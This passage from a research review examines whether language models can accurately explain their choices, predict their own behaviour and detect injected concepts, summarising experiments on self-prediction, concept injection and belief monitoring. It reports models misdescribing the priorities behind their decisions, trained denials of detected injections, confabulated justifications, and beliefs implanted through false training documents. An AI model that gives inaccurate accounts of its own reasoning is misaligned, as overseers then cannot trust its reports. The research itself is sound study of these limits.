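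On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one identified by the formula only 61.0% of the time. This match rate ranged from 37% (GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning, on software problems) to 85% (GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning, on policy problems). When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

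Some mismatches come from cases where two attributes contributed almost equally and either would be a fair answer. The named attribute differed from the calculated one 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was least clear, and 11% of the time in the quarter where it was clearest.

The formula could also be wrong, so the researchers tested 314 mismatches directly. Hiding the ratings for the attribute the formula identified changed the model's choice in 59% of these cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The formula was therefore the better guide in these cases, although the named attribute often mattered too.

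Models also report their general priorities poorly. Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities and diagnostic decisions, then inferred how much weight each model gave to avoiding missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals. They also asked the models to report these weights. The table shows how often the inferred and the reported weights, each combined with the model's stated probabilities, predicted the model's decision.

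| Model | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% |

The stated probabilities are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the costs. The researchers chose the inferred costs to fit these decisions, which gave those costs an advantage. Even so, a 24% match rate is lower than the one in three expected from picking randomly among three options, so GPT-5 with minimal reasoning described its own priorities very badly.

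The two kinds of report require different information. A model can estimate how likely a patient is to have kidney disease from the patient's age, blood pressure and medical history. To explain why it recommended a test, it needs information about how those facts affected its decision, which the patient's record does not contain. It can still give a plausible explanation based on what usually matters in medicine. For example, it might repeat what doctors often say, that missing an illness is far worse than a false alarm, even if its own decisions give the two mistakes similar weight.

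## Whether models look inward when they report a belief

A model's report of a belief, like its explanation of a choice, may draw on information about the model itself. If the model can look inward, asking it "Do you believe that p?" could reveal something that asking "Is p true?" would not.

Hunger is a standard example of *privileged access*. People know they are hungry without observing their own behavior, while others have to infer it from what they say and do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) applies the idea strictly to language models, so a model's report about itself doesn't count as evidence of privileged access if an observer could reliably work out the same thing from the model's input and output.

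Some reports that seem to come from looking inward do not meet this standard. In one experiment, a model could correctly report its *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks the next token. Aoki and colleagues describe a later study in which the reports depended on the style of the text instead. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and a second model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

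### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. For example, they had a model continue a list of animals, then asked it in a separate conversation what the second letter of its answer would be. They trained each model on 30,000 such questions about itself and trained other models on the same facts about that model.

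On new sets of questions, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%), so the advantage in predicting oneself does not come from one model being more capable. After training on another model's answers changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions fit its new behavior (35.4%) better than its old behavior (21.7%).

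These models are outdated, but the explanation Binder and colleagues suggest is still relevant. A model may work out which animal it would name and then pick out the second letter. This *self-simulation* resembles transparency, because the model predicts its answer by considering the original question. It would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the tone of a movie review, because they had to predict without writing anything first.

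More recent models show some of this ability without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models did. In one task, GPT-5.2 predicted which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. These predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers did. However, in a smaller model, the researchers found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, which would improve the prediction without the model looking inward.

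A model could also predict itself best simply because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in 21 open models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

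prompted preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), after a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

Some of the models had near-twins that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers the question, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match its twin's.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, so misunderstanding cannot explain the failure. But questions about good English are about the world, and a model can answer them from what it has learned about grammar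 without consulting the probability of either sentence.

The result casts doubt on earlier evidence for introspection, including the P(IK) test in which two models predicted each other's successes, because those experiments did not control for similarity in this way. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not rule out introspection in larger commercial models.

### Noticing an injected concept

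Researchers can check a model's report more directly if they have put a known concept into its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this *concept injection*. He recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for "bread". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

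To succeed, the model had to identify the injected concept and report the injection before mentioning the word, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

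An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "Yes" to any question. Lindsey found no sign of this when he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of small models, found that injections pushed Llama 3.1 8B toward "Yes" just as strongly when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater.

Noticing an injection is also different from knowing what it contains. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent responses. But when it named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. They conclude that the model detects that something is odd but not what it is. This kind of detection alone would not let a model find out what it believes.

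Models may also detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections normally and 63.8% after researchers removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms, by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. "I don't detect anything" can therefore be a trained denial, much like "As an AI, I don't have beliefs".

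Post-training suppresses these reports, but it also gave Gemma the ability to detect injections. After pre-training alone, Gemma reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were. The ability to detect them appeared only with training that contrasts preferred replies with rejected ones.

### Predicting the strength of a belief

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested self-reports about belief more directly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions containing a false suggestion, such as that New York is the capital of France, and let the models reason before answering. "Paris" and "New York" then compete as answers inside the model.

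To measure each answer's strength, the researchers took representations from the model's activations as it reasoned. They inserted each one in place of "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and had the model continue the text. The *belief dominance* of "Paris" is the share of representations whose continuations contain that word. If 900 of 2,000 representations produced "Paris", its score would be 0.45.

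This score measures how prominent an answer is in the model's processing, which is not quite a degree of belief, since New York can be prominent even when the model rejects it. But the score does relate to the model's choice. When the researchers strengthened the answer a model had not chosen, the model's preference moved in the expected direction in 67% to 85% of cases.

They then sorted the scores into low, medium and high and tested whether the models could predict them. Each model saw 30 questions labeled 1, 2 or 3, was told only that the numbers measured its "brain activation", and had to label the remaining questions. On factual questions the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma reached 39% to 43%, while Llama barely beat guessing.

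To check whether the models were just finding patterns in the text, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a representation of the false answer without changing the question. Gemma then rated that answer's strength as high on 47% of questions, up from 17%. They take this as preliminary evidence that models can monitor their own beliefs.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that neither this experiment nor concept injection establishes introspection in a strong sense. They set two conditions:

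- *Privileged access*: the report has to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not provide.
- *Second-order computation*: the report has to come from a representation *about* another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

A model could satisfy the first condition without the second. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect interventions reliably, but it would only be reacting to size. Likewise, a model uses its internal states to judge whether a review is positive, but this isn't usually called introspection.

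Singh and colleagues tested whether the belief-strength result meets the first condition by training simple classifiers on the same questions. The classifiers received only the model's initial representations of two names, before any layer had combined them with the rest of the text. For the question about France, with Rome as the false suggestion, one classifier would receive "France" and "Rome", and the other "Paris" and "Rome". Neither could detect that the prompt contained a false claim. The table gives the percentage of strength labels that each predicted correctly.

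| | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Classifier shown the subject and the false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Classifier shown the true and false answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every column of the table, perhaps because they could pick up how common each name is. The table doesn't compare ability fairly, since the classifiers trained on 450 questions and the models saw only 30 examples. But it shows that much of the information needed for the task is available without access to the model's beliefs. Singh and colleagues accept that a better-designed version of the test might still demonstrate privileged access.

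They also dispute the injection check. Injecting a representation of New York changes what the model has to work with when it considers the name, so its prediction could change even if it is only judging names. The strength scores also came from an earlier run in which the model reasoned about each question, but in the prediction task it doesn't answer the question. Even a correct prediction might therefore be a forecast, as in self-prediction, rather than a reading of a current state.

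### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Concept injection satisfies the first condition because the text doesn't reveal the injection. But in Lindsey's trials, the claims "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always either both true or both false. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations unchanged and filled the prompt with sentences such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept.

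At first, models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that it had not. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected some real injections and rarely reported one when nothing had happened, but they also labeled gaslight trials as injections. The table shows the percentage of trials in which three other models reported an injection.

| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B |
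|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Injected a concept | 11 | 36 | 0 |
| Used the gaslight prompt | 49 | 33 | 4 |

Gemma reported an injection far more often after the gaslight prompt than after a real injection. But only two answers were available, so a model that detected the strange prompt had no better way to report it. The researchers therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, but the models still could not reliably tell the two interventions apart. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B identified 40% of real injections but attributed another 38% to the prompt. In 55% of gaslight trials, it answered that nothing had happened.

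Singh and colleagues conclude that the original results may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Two details limit what the new results can show. The model could see the gaslight sentences, so it could have recognized that condition just by reading, and its failure to do so may have little to do with introspection. Also, their injections worked best in layers 2 to 8, close to the input, while Lindsey's worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. An early injection may be harder to distinguish from a change in the text.

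Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They judge this by whether the report depends on the internal change, through an internal route, and does more than translate the change directly into words. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three small models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among positions.

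Accuracy stayed low when the researchers put the concept words into the text instead of injecting them. It also stayed low with random patterns of the same size, so the models were not just responding to the size of the change. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and another helped determine which position it named. This is good evidence of an internal route from the change to the report. It doesn't show that the model represents the change as a fact about itself, which Singh and colleagues require, so the dispute is partly about what counts as "introspection".

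The ability is also fragile. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models whether their computation had been altered, and their answers were no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). Yet probes detected the changes with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models where they were tested. A third model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that their models located best, which may explain much of the difference between their results and Ferrara's.

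### Why transparent answers survive

Singh and colleagues criticize the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states, and explicitly exclude transparent procedures such as Byrne's from that criticism. A model that answers "Do you believe that p?" by considering whether p is true doesn't have to notice an injected concept, consult the probability of a sentence or rate the strength of its own representations. Failing at these tasks is therefore no evidence that its answer about p is wrong.

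A transparent answer can meet the first of the two conditions. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When asked whether it believes this, it considers Australia and says "Yes", which correctly reports its belief. An observer who saw only the question would probably have predicted "No", so the report depends on something inside the model. But the model has done nothing second-order, because it has represented only Australia and not its own belief. The observer could have learned as much by asking, "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"

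Other questions about the model itself can't be answered by thinking about the world. Thinking about Australia won't tell the model how it formed its belief about Sydney, for example whether it came from one bad source or from confusing the largest city with the capital. A model can look for a source in the conversation, but even that can go wrong. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an intervention on the activations of open models that made their reasoning confidently misreport what the prompt had asked. It proposes that the intervention corrupted what the models would have checked against, so they made up a justification instead.

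There is better evidence that models can report what drives their choices. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and others, who trained GPT-4o on example choices between products such as condos. The choices followed randomly chosen weights for the products' features. The weights were never stated in training, but the model's reports of them correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices, and at 0.74 after practice at accurate reporting. Because the weights were random, the model could not have worked them out from common sense. However, it may have stored a fact about its preferences during training instead of observing how it makes a decision.

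Holding a belief firmly can mean being confident in it or resisting pressure to abandon it. A model can judge how confident it is that Sydney is the capital of Australia by considering how likely that is, but facts about Australia don't show whether it would back down if someone objected. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict, among other things, whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior, so a researcher would learn more by objecting and observing the response.

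Transparency also cannot reveal whether a developer deliberately trained a belief into a model. If training on false documents has convinced a model that cakes bake at 450°F, it will still conclude 450°F when it thinks about cakes. In the experiments on implanted facts, warning such models about their training made little difference. The developer's training records would settle the question because they would contain the false documents.
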